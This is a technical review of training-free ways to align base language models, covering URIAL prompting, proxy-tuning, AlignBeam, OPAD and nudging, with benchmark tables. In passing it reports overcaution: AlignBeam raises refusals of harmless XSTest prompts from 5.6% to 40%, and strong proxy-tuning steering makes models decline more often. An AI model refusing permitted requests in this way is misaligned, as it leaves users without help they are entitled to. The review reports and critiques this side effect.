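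Decoding settings matter, but examples in the prompt also made a large difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test Zhao and colleagues used. This version of AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. Without examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of these comparisons. With URIAL it won about 8%, and with three examples from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 instructions and answers written with GPT-4 Turbo, it won 12.5%. The gap may be larger than on MT-Bench because a dull answer can earn partial credit on MT-Bench's ten-point scale but simply loses an AlpacaEval comparison.

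The written rules seem to add little. Zhao and colleagues tried every combination of the three examples with and without the system prompt, and found that the system prompt made no clear difference. First-turn scores rose with the number of examples either way. But the prompt they print differs from the 2023 version of URIAL. The rules in their version concern the range of tasks and the quality of answers, not safety, and none of the examples, which cover renewable energy, a sum about hair clips and how to deep-fry a turkey, includes a refusal. MT-Bench has no category for harmful requests either, so the experiment doesn't show whether safety rules work.

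Some later evidence suggests that instructions do not work well without examples. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7b only the system prompt from URIAL. It scored 2.24 out of 5 for safety, compared with 4.42 with the full prompt, and its overall average fell from 4.15 to 2.98. A worked refusal gives a base model a pattern to continue, whereas an instruction such as "decline dangerous requests" only describes the behaviour.

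The answers in the examples also have to match their questions. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that random labels do surprisingly little harm in classification tasks. They tested whether the same is true of open-ended instructions by changing which answer followed which question.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
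| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answer from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answer from another category | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Examples containing only answers worked almost as well as correct question-answer pairs, so the model evidently picks up most of what it needs from the form of a good answer. Mismatched pairs were usually worse than no examples, especially when the answer's style was also wrong for the question, such as a poem in place of a calculation. These pairs gave the model a pattern of answers unrelated to their questions to continue. With six shuffled examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1.

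URIAL changes a model's predictions mainly at the start of an answer, where Lin and colleagues had found the largest differences between base and aligned models. Zhao and colleagues had Mistral-7B-v0.2 predict the tokens of 25 ready-made answers, with and without URIAL. The two sets of predictions differed considerably for the first few tokens and then became almost identical. Later in an answer, the text already written influences the model in the same direction as the prompt. After fine-tuning, even on only three examples, the model's predictions differed from the base model's throughout the answers.

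### More examples, and fine-tuning on the same ones

Newer models accept far longer prompts, which leaves room for more examples. Zhao and colleagues tried up to 50 SkillMix examples with Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 with Llama-3.1-8B. First-turn scores rose until the prompt held somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. Beyond 100 examples, Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. Second-turn scores kept falling, eventually below those of the unprompted base model.

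Classification can benefit from more examples than open-ended chat does. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on Banking77, in which a model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. The model was close to random guessing with one to five examples and was still improving between 50 and 70 examples per type. Each new example adds information about where one type ends and another begins. In open-ended chat, a handful of examples conveys the manner of answering, and further examples can add little.

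Selecting examples carefully helped more than simply adding more of them. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 candidates for a fourth URIAL example and kept the one with the best MT-Bench score. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more examples chosen the same way raised it to 7.81, still below the aligned version's 8.27. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because the examples were selected on the same questions used for the reported scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the fourth example helped Llama-3.1-8B but slightly hurt Mistral-7B-v0.2. Examples selected for Mistral did not reliably help other models.

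The same researchers compared prompting with fine-tuning for developers who have only a few good examples. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods performed about equally on the first turn with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to catch up. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, even though its examples, like those in the prompt, were single exchanges. The models apparently learn something about answering from fine-tuning that carries over to conversations, whereas they mostly learn the examples' format from a prompt.

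### Small models and other languages

A prompt should be most useful where instruction data is scarce, as it is for most languages other than English. Ponce and Etchegoyhen tested this in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025), using translations of the just-eval-instruct questions and of URIAL. They used GPT-4 as the judge and left safety out of their averages.

The Basque test is the closest to a real case. It used Latxa 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on Basque text. Unprompted, the model averaged 2.98. The URIAL prompt raised this to 3.99, and the aligned version reached 4.57, so the prompt supplied almost two thirds of the aligned version's improvement without any Basque training examples. The prompted model nearly matched the aligned version in answering in Basque and in safety. The largest gap was in depth, where it scored 3.55 against 4.44.

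In English, URIAL came very close to the aligned version of one model and fell far short of another:

| Base model, English | Unprompted | URIAL | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |

The 4.27 for EuroLLM 9B is a little uncertain because another table in the paper gives 4.09. The detailed scores beside the 4.09 are identical to the Spanish ones, which looks like a copying error.

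Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that the contrast is explained by preference training, which the aligned Llama models had received and the aligned EuroLLM models had not. This fits the 2023 Mistral result, in which URIAL beat a model that had only been fine-tuned, but not the Llama-2-70b result, since that model's chat version had a great deal of preference training. Most likely, URIAL can match light alignment training and some of the older, heavier kind, but not the alignment training Meta was using by 2024.

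Small models gained a lot from the prompt but used it unreliably. Without it, Llama 3.2 1B wrote unrequested computer code in 19% of its answers. The URIAL prompt almost eliminated this, but 13.4% of the model's answers with the prompt reached the 2,048-token limit, compared with 4.75% without it and none for the aligned version. An average score can hide such failures, since a judge may still give some credit to an answer that opens well and then repeats itself for pages.

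With URIAL, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.69 for safety in Spanish, compared with 4.79 in English. The aligned model scored 4.93 in Spanish. Expanding the prompt to 12 examples, a third of them about harmful requests, raised the base model's Spanish score to 4.85. In English, 12 examples also worked better than three for both of the larger models, although Lin and colleagues had not found eight better than three. With 24 examples, quality usually fell, and EuroLLM 1.7B broke down, probably because the prompt left too little room within the model's 4,096-token limit.

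### Choosing the style systematically

Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL's examples by hand and did not test which features of the style mattered. Hua and colleagues tried to measure this. For a candidate example $c$ and a quality $v$, such as depth or safety, they calculated the example's "value impact":

$$\bar{\delta}_c^{\,v} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[v(o_{q,c}) - v(o_q)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is a set of 50 test questions, $o_q$ is the base model's answer to question $q$ without the example, and $o_{q,c}$ is its answer with the example in the prompt. A language model scores both answers. A value impact of 0.5 for depth means that the example raised the depth score by half a point on average.

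Different examples improved different qualities. Numbered instructions for a French press coffee maker improved helpfulness and clarity the most. A long letter to a landlord about a broken window improved depth the most, but lowered clarity by 0.67 points. An example in which the assistant refused to write insults to post about a classmate, and suggested talking to a teacher or counsellor, raised safety by 1.95 points.

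Next, Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the 20 best ordinary examples in several styles. The originals had an average value impact of 0.18 across the six qualities. Making them longer raised this to 0.37, and a warmer tone raised it to 0.54. Combining length, a warm tone and a structure of introduction, steps and summary raised it to 1.02. Examples about harmful requests worked best when rewritten as a refusal followed by useful advice. This experiment supports URIAL's basic design more than any of the earlier ones, because it changed only the style of the answers and kept the questions the same.

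Ranking the examples first improved results less than restyling them did. A set of three restyled examples from the top of the ranking had an average value impact of 1.53, compared with 1.43 for a similar set of randomly chosen examples.

The balanced version of the final prompt, with two ordinary examples and one refusal, slightly outperformed URIAL on Llama-2-7b (4.16 against 4.15) and Mistral-7B (4.60 against 4.50), but scored slightly lower on OLMo-7B (3.48 against 3.51), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The version with three ordinary examples and no refusal raised Mistral-7B's MT-Bench average from 6.46 to 6.74 but cut Llama-2-7b's safety score from 4.42 to 2.81.

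Hua and colleagues argue that the gains come from better content, not longer answers. Their OLMo results give this some support, because two versions of the prompt beat URIAL on AlpacaEval questions with slightly shorter answers. But on Mistral-7B, answers averaged 277 words with the best version and 197 with URIAL, so length could easily have influenced the judge. Even after this much optimisation, three examples in a good style bring a 7B base model to about the level that URIAL reached with a handwritten prompt.

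### Base models from 2025 and 2026

The newest general-purpose base models in these URIAL tests date from late 2024. Later base models have often been trained on instruction data, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* cites evidence that even a small share of this data helps a model handle complex instructions. These models may therefore need URIAL less, or follow its examples better. The available evidence on them comes from tests with other prompts, mostly on mathematics.

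Researchers still don't rely on bare questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes base models as unstable when they answer directly, so it uses three examples to get usable answers from base models including OLMo 3. It runs each test twice, once with lists and bold type in the examples and once without, because base models tend to copy the formatting. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found that Qwen base models did badly on mathematics and other benchmarks when they had to answer in a strict format without examples, and notes that base models are generally poorly suited to such tests.

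A prompt with a few good examples can also leave much of a newer model's ability unused. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base received a standard prompt with four worked problems and solved 52.3% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. When the researchers also began its answer with "Alright,", it solved 83.0%. Such opening cues added 16 to 43 percentage points for the four Qwen3 and Olmo base models tested with the four-example prompt, while the aligned Olmo Instruct gained only 1.6.

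A poor few-shot score in a comparison with guide models therefore does not show that the base model lacked the ability. Adding one word at the start of the answer raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score by 30 points, and a guide model might supply that word without anyone having to find it. Some trained models are just as sensitive. A version of Olmo-3-32B trained by reinforcement learning solved 89.7% of the problems with the prompt from its training and 54.3% with a different one. Adding an opening cue raised the lower score to 92.4%.

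## Adding a guide model's scores at every token

The most direct way for a guide model to steer a base model is to add its scores to the base model's own at every token. Two groups published the same formula for this, one as emulated fine-tuning (October 2023) and the other as proxy-tuning (January 2024).

### The formula and an example

Three models read the question and the answer so far: the large base model, a small aligned model, and the small base model from which developers made the aligned one. Each gives every token in the vocabulary a logit. The software combines the three:

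$$s_{\text{combined}} = s_{\text{large base}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{small aligned}} - s_{\text{small base}})$$

It then applies the softmax, picks a token and appends it to the text that all three models read at the next step. The bracketed term is the change that alignment training made to the small model's scores, and $\alpha$ (alpha) sets how much of that change to add. Liu and colleagues fixed alpha at 1 in their main experiments rather than tuning it. They took the formula from DExperts, a 2021 method for controlling text attributes such as toxicity.

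Suppose a user asks for a sum whose answer is 17, and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The large base model gives "Question" the highest score, as if it were writing a list of exercises.

| Token | Large base | Small aligned | Small base | Combined (alpha = 1) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9% | 90% |
| "Question" | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 67% | 3% |
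| "17" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 24% | 7% |

The two small models give "17" the same logit, so its combined logit is still 2. Its probability drops from 24% to 7% because the probabilities must add up to 100% and "Sure" now takes most of the total. Once "Sure" is in the text, all three models score the tokens again, so "17" can still be chosen later. A lower alpha weakens the small models' effect. At 0.5, "Sure" would reach only 51%, while at 2 it would pass 99%.

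When alpha is 1, the same sum has a second reading:

$$s_{\text{combined}} = s_{\text{small aligned}} + (s_{\text{large base}} - s_{\text{small base}})$$

This version starts from the small aligned model, which by itself gives "Sure" a probability of 86%, and the bracketed term is the change due to larger-scale pre-training. Liu and colleagues compare it to contrastive decoding, an earlier method that subtracts a small base model's scores from a large one's.

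The output is the same under both readings, but they suggest different baselines. Under the first, proxy-tuning succeeds if it beats the large base model, while under the second it has to beat the small aligned model. The second test is harder and fairer, because anyone who can run the combination could run the small aligned model alone.

### Emulated fine-tuning and its derivation

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derive the formula from a theory of what fine-tuning does. They treat it as reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the base model. On this view, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

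$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The best model is the base model with the probability of each answer scaled up or down according to that answer's reward. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The scaled values must still be divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

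The argument then runs backwards. Take any fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ and its base, and define the reward as $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{ft}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The fine-tuned model is then exactly the solution for that reward, even if its developers never used reinforcement learning. A pair of small models therefore supplies a reward, and nothing prevents anyone from pairing it with a larger base model:

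$$\pi_{\text{emulated}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{large}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}^{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product and the quotient into a sum and a difference, which gives the proxy-tuning formula with alpha set to 1. Normalising over whole answers would mean summing over every answer the model could write, so Mitchell and colleagues approximate this by normalising at each token.

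Any pair of models defines a reward in this way, so the derivation cannot show that a 70B model should follow the reward learned by a 7B model. Whether small-scale tuning transfers well has to be tested by experiment. For instance, a small chat model might have learned to hedge on questions it can't answer reliably, and adding the difference in logits would pass that hedging on to a large model that can answer them.

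Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the hoped-for result with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small aligned model favors places but doesn't single out the right one. The small base model spreads its probability over places and the year of his birth. Dividing the aligned model's probabilities by the small base model's leaves a preference for places over years. The large base model favors the right city over other places, but it also gives probability to the year. Applying the preference to its predictions makes the right city the most likely answer.

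They tested this division of labour by combining the scales in both directions. "Up-scaling" pairs a large base model with small-scale tuning, and "down-scaling" pairs a small base model with large-scale tuning. They used the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with small base models of 7 billion weights and large ones of 65 to 180 billion. The prompts were 256 everyday requests from a dialogue collection and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied.

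On average, up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the factuality gap between the small aligned model and the large one. Down-scaling mainly improved helpfulness. These results fit the idea that a model's factual knowledge comes from pre-training and its way of answering from fine-tuning. They also suggest that a small guide provides only part of the helpfulness that large-scale tuning would.

The factuality scores are not very reliable, though. When Mitchell and colleagues had people check 100 answers, the people and GPT-4 agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. The researchers had chosen a model that made an error in about half its answers, so guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. They re-examined 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. The direction of the result is probably right, but the 70% is a rough figure.

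The same arithmetic can also combine training goals. The researchers trained one 7B model purely for helpfulness and another purely for harmlessness, and gave the two differences adjustable weights. Changing the weights smoothly traded one goal against the other, and using a 70B base model improved results across the whole range. Adding or removing example refusals in a prompt can shift this balance too, but only in steps.

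The formula divides by the small base model's probability for each token, so a token with a probability near zero can end up with a very high score, but this problem seems small in practice. Mitchell and colleagues tried switching off the large model's correction for tokens to which the small aligned model gave a low probability. A mild version of this filter reduced errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, and a stricter version raised them to 0.352.

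They also found that the up-scaled model mostly wrote what the small aligned model would have written anyway. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the two differed substantially at only a few tokens, one of which was part of the calorie figure. This is how the second reading of the formula should look when it works, with a small assistant doing most of the writing and a large model correcting some of the facts.

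### Proxy-tuning on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on standard benchmarks. They steered the 13B and 70B base models of Llama 2 with the 7B chat model and its base version, using greedy decoding. The benchmarks were GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaFarm (a set of open-ended instructions) and ToxiGen, which tests whether a model given a list of hateful statements adds another.

| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
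|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers both true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and Meta's chat version. They divided the gain from proxy-tuning by the gain from real tuning on each of five tests, then averaged the results. The results varied widely. Proxy-tuning closed 97% of the gap on open-ended instructions but only 53% on mathematics, and more than 100% on the open TruthfulQA questions, where it beat the chat model.

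Most of that 88% comes from the guide. The same calculation for the 7B chat model alone gives about 76%, so the 70B base model adds roughly 12 points. The base model helps on every test that left room for improvement, but its contribution is much smaller than the jump from 3.7 to 88.0 suggests. The results also don't show how much of that jump a prompt with examples would have produced.

The TruthfulQA result needs a similar correction. At 70B, the proxy-tuned model gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, and was only slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering at decoding time may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. But the 7B chat model also beat the 70B chat model on the combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, 81.3% to 79.6%, and it is very unlikely to have preserved more knowledge. On the multiple-choice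 version, the 70B chat model scored well above the proxy-tuned model. The proxy-tuned model may simply have inherited the small chat model's tendency to contradict misleading questions, which also appears in the phrases that proxy-tuning promotes most.

When Liu and colleagues varied alpha, which sets the strength of the steering, from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, truthfulness kept rising, while informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then declined. They think strong steering makes the model decline to answer more often. A refusal contains no falsehood, so choosing alpha by truthfulness alone would favor a value that is too high.

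#### Guides for a single task

The guide can be a model fine-tuned for one task rather than a general assistant. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the GSM8K training problems and used it to steer the larger base models. The 70B base model contributed a good deal to the results. The guide alone solved 40.6% of the test problems, the steered 70B model solved 53.9%, and a 70B model trained directly on the same data solved 67.9%. On trivia questions, the corresponding scores were 55.8%, 62.7% and 63.1%.

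Over 99% of the steered models' solutions followed the format of the GSM8K training set, where each solution ends with four hash signs and the answer. The large models would not be expected to use this format on their own, so the difference in logits can evidently make a very unlikely token the most likely one when the guide gives it a high probability.

Results were weaker on programming. The guide was CodeLlama-7B-Python, a version of Llama 2 further trained on code. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the tests.

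| Test and base model | Base alone | 7B code guide alone | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval, 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 |
| CodexEval, 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000, 13B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 |
| DS-1000, 70B | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Only one of the four combinations beat the guide, and by less than two points. In the other three, the guide scored higher on its own. On the second reading of the formula, the bracketed term was supposed to add the benefits of scale, but in these three cases it lowered the guide's score. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pre-training does not help a model that already specialises in code.

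The researchers also tried steering GPT-3.5, a commercial model whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. OpenAI's service returned only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a half-written answer, so they had to use multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. They trained Llama-2-7B as the guide on news articles retrieved for the test questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The guide scored only 37.2% by itself, so even the difference between two weaker models helped a stronger one. But the 2.3-point gain is modest, given that the guide was trained on articles picked to match the test.

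### When the vocabularies differ

Adding logits token by token only makes sense if all the models have the same vocabulary, as the Llama 2 models do. Models from different developers usually have different vocabularies. One may treat "unhelpful" as a single token while another splits it in two, which leaves no matching pair of scores to add. This severely limits the choice of guide, and a group can't use the method if its new base model has its own vocabulary and no small aligned model shares it.

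*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* avoids the problem by making every model predict bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte. The method lists the valid token sequences that begin with the existing text, groups them by the byte that would come next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. If the text so far ends in "hypot", words such as "hypothesis" and "hypothetical" both count towards "h". Once each model has a distribution over the next byte, the proxy-tuning formula applies as before.

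In the paper's test with Llama-3.1-8B and the small OLMo 2 pair, prompts for the aligned model used its proper chat format, and prompts for the two base models used a plain question-and-answer format.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo 2 1B guide alone | Proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K, five examples in the prompt | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, no examples | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

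On AlpacaEval, the large model added nothing to the guide's score. The GSM8K result is the best evidence from proxy-tuning that a guide can add something that examples do not, because the base model had five solved problems in its prompt and still gained 21 points from a guide that was worse at mathematics. It isn't conclusive, since prompting can do more than five examples achieve, as the effect of a single opening word on Qwen3-14B-Base showed. The MMLU gain is less informative, because the base score of 27.8% is barely above guessing.

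#### AlignBeam

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) take a cheaper route in AlignBeam, a method aimed only at safety. At each step it takes the guide's 50 likeliest tokens, turns them into text, and re-encodes that text with the other model's vocabulary. If the result is a single token, its new score is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

$$\alpha\,p_{\text{guide}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{base}}$$

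By default, AlignBeam drops any guide token that becomes several tokens in the other model's vocabulary, which affects about 12% of guide tokens when the models come from different families. Alpha is the guide's share of the mixture, normally one half, which differs from its meaning in proxy-tuning. Unlike proxy-tuning, AlignBeam doesn't subtract a small base model's scores.

The mixing usually stops after six tokens. AlignBeam produces three openings this way, lets the base model finish each one alone, and has a small judge model choose the safest answer. The window is short because refusals take shape early. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, mixing just three tokens raised the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to 92.7%.

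The comparison with simpler methods on the same base model matters most. All figures are percentages of requests refused, where a response counts as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot assist".

| Method | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JBB-Benign (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Safety prompt | 15.6 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
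| Fixed refusal opening | 97.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| AlignBeam | 94.4 | 79.6 | 22.3 | 26.0 |

The safety prompt did not help, which agrees with the earlier finding that URIAL's rules do little for a base model without the examples. But Chawla and colleagues did not try a prompt with worked refusals, the part of URIAL that improves safety most, so we know that a guide beats bare instructions but not whether it beats a good prompt.

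The fixed opening, "I cannot comply with that request because...", needs no guide and blocked slightly more harmful requests than AlignBeam did. But it isn't a serious option for an assistant, because it also goes in front of answers to harmless questions. Only 24% to 29% of those answers were counted as refusals, so the scoring probably ignored the opening itself.

Some of AlignBeam's effect may not come from the guide's alignment. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the aligned guide, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with its base version, refusals on AdvBench fell only to 69.4%, still four times the unsteered rate. They credit the search over several openings, but they also report that a single opening with no judge works about as well on harmful requests, which makes that explanation doubtful. A likelier explanation is that Qwen's base models are already partly aligned, since Qwen3-8B-Base refused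 91.9% of the AdvBench requests on its own.

That model shares a vocabulary with the guide, so Chawla and colleagues could also run proxy-tuning on it. AlignBeam produced more safe answers than proxy-tuning on five of six sets of harmful requests. The gap was widest on HarmBench's contextual requests, where AlignBeam gained 25.8 percentage points and proxy-tuning 4.9, though that set has only 62 prompts. They attribute the gap to proxy-tuning subtracting a fixed direction at every token, but the adjustment can change from token to token because the three models score each one afresh. AlignBeam's judge may have helped. Using the guide's probabilities directly may also have helped, because the guide's refusals then count in full even where its base version already favored refusing.

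On WildJailbreak, a set of longer, disguised requests, AlignBeam raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate only from 13.3% to 19.7%. It also raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest, a test of excessive caution, from 5.6% to 40.0%.

### Proxy-tuning with models of equal size

Later papers often use proxy-tuning as a baseline, and it can score very poorly. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared eight existing ways of combining models on 18 tasks. The two that combine logits, proxy-tuning and simple logit merging, averaged 18.97 points, compared with 31.15 for methods that route each question to one model.

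Proxy-tuning's scores were also erratic. It raised the base model from 27.2% to 44.5% on GSM8K and from 14.5 to 37.3 on open-ended instructions, but stayed below the aligned model on both. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA it scored 2.8%, compared with 10.4% for the base model and 29.0% for the aligned model. On CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should not fulfill, it scored 7.3%, compared with 11.9% for the base model and 53.1% for the aligned model.

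These numbers say little about proxy-tuning as its inventors meant it. All the models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with further alignment training. If the large base model and the small base model are the same model, they cancel out of the formula:

$$s_{\text{base}} + (s_{\text{aligned}} - s_{\text{base}}) = s_{\text{aligned}}$$

Proxy-tuning should then reproduce the aligned model exactly, apart from sampling randomness. But it scored 2.8% and the aligned model scored 29.0%, so Feng and colleagues must have combined something else. They may have subtracted the fine-tuned model instead of the base model, or given the models prompts in different formats. Either way, the experiment didn't use a small model to guide a larger one, so it didn't test whether proxy-tuning can transfer alignment to larger models.

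### One model with and without a prompt

The contrast can also come from a single model, run on the same question once with an instruction and once without. The difference between the two sets of logits shows what the instruction changed, and software can then amplify that change. This method doesn't require a small aligned model or matching vocabularies.

*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, uses two opposing prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, one describing a careful, respectful assistant and the other a hostile one. The difference between the model's scores under the two prompts replaces the difference between the small models' scores in the proxy-tuning formula. Trache compared the steered answers with ones that users had accepted, using automatic scores for toxicity, insults, threats and similar qualities. At an alpha of 0.25, steering moved the answers 8.7% further from the accepted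 ones, and at 2.2 it brought them 12.7% closer, with almost no loss on MMLU. But Trache measured everything against the unsteered model and never tried the respectful prompt by itself.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, did make that comparison. Their method, OPAD, adds a "principle" to the prompt, such as an instruction to behave like an experienced researcher. Leaving aside an extra term for the preceding token, it calculates

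$$s_{\text{combined}} = s_{\text{with}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,(s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}})$$

so $1/\beta$ plays the part of alpha. Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for general requests and 2 for personalised ones. In one of their examples, the principle asks for the manner of a charismatic poet. The model ignored it and gave a direct answer when it had only the prompt, and became poetic under OPAD.

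OPAD was then compared with a plain prompt stating the same principle, on 400 questions per test. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights judged the pairs of answers, and any pairs not counted below were ties.

| Model | General dialogue: OPAD wins / loses | Personalised answers: OPAD wins / loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 32.5% / 24.8% | 30.3% / 22.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.5% / 27.5% | 56.0% / 7.5% |
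| Vicuna-13B | 46.8% / 25.3% | 46.5% / 15.3% |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.5% / 27.3% | 39.5% / 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 29.8% / 14.0% | 40.8% / 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.0% / 7.3% | 24.5% / 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.5% / 16.5% | 35.0% / 15.0% |

OPAD beat the plain prompt in every row. The margin was large for personalised answers but often slim for general dialogue, where the two methods nearly tied on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo, which judged a smaller set of models, also preferred OPAD. Some of this advantage may reflect the judges' preference for answers that make it obvious they are following instructions. Zhu and colleagues admit that OPAD can make answers formulaic or rigid. When they halved $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 for personalised answers, OPAD's win rate fell from 57.0% to 39.0%, and it lost more often than it won.

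Nearly all of these models had already learned to follow instructions. The closest test of steering a base model without training used Pythia-2.8B, which comes from a family of base models, and the benefit was small. In general dialogue, OPAD won about 130 comparisons against the plain principle and lost 99. It roughly tied with a prompt containing five example answers, winning 28.8% of comparisons and losing 27.3%. On personalised questions it did worse than the same model with no principle at all, winning 26.3% and losing 30.8%. Amplifying an instruction helps only if the model already responds to it in roughly the right way, which small base models often fail to do.

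## Letting a guide model write only the uncertain words

Proxy-tuning runs three models for every token, although a base model and its aligned version would choose the same token at most positions. Nudging uses the guide only where the base model appears uncertain about the next token. Fei and colleagues released the method in October 2024 and published it in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Nudging needs one guide model and no matching small base model. The guide can come from any model family because the two models exchange text instead of scores.

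### The loop

The base model writes as long as its most likely token has at least a set probability, the threshold $\gamma$ (gamma):

$$\max_v P_{\text{base}}(v \mid q, a) \geq \gamma$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ is the answer so far. When the probability falls below the threshold, four things happen:

1. The software gives the guide the question and the answer so far, in the guide's own chat format.
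2. The guide continues the answer for up to 16 tokens.
3. If the guide produces an end marker within those tokens, the software adds the whole continuation and stops.
4. Otherwise the software keeps only the first word of the continuation, and the base model carries on from there.

The guide decides when to stop because the base model never learned to. To break loops, the software deletes any stretch of more than 16 tokens that the base model repeats from earlier in the answer, then turns to the guide. It also ends the answer if the guide supplies the same word three times in a row.

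In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a school basketball team, the coach calls back 26 of them, and the model must work out how many miss the cut. Llama-2-70b alone answers 21 and shows no working. The table shows the loop when the same model has Llama-2-13b-chat as its guide and the threshold is 0.4. The words come from the published example, which omits part of the answer, but the probabilities and the final step are invented.

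| Base model's top probability | Writer | Text added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Guide | "Sure," |
| 0.30 | Guide | "I'd" |
| At least 0.4 at every token | Base | "love to help you with that. I'm not sure I understand..." |
| 0.25 | Guide | "So," |
| 0.35 | Guide | "let's" |
| At least 0.4 at every token | Base | "start with the...", and eventually the correct answer, 17 |
| 0.20 | Guide | An end marker, so the answer stops |

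In the third row, the base model's text strays from the problem, and the guide can't write anything until the base model's confidence drops. The words "So, let's" then lead the base model to work through the problem in steps. None of the four guide words in the table contains any arithmetic.

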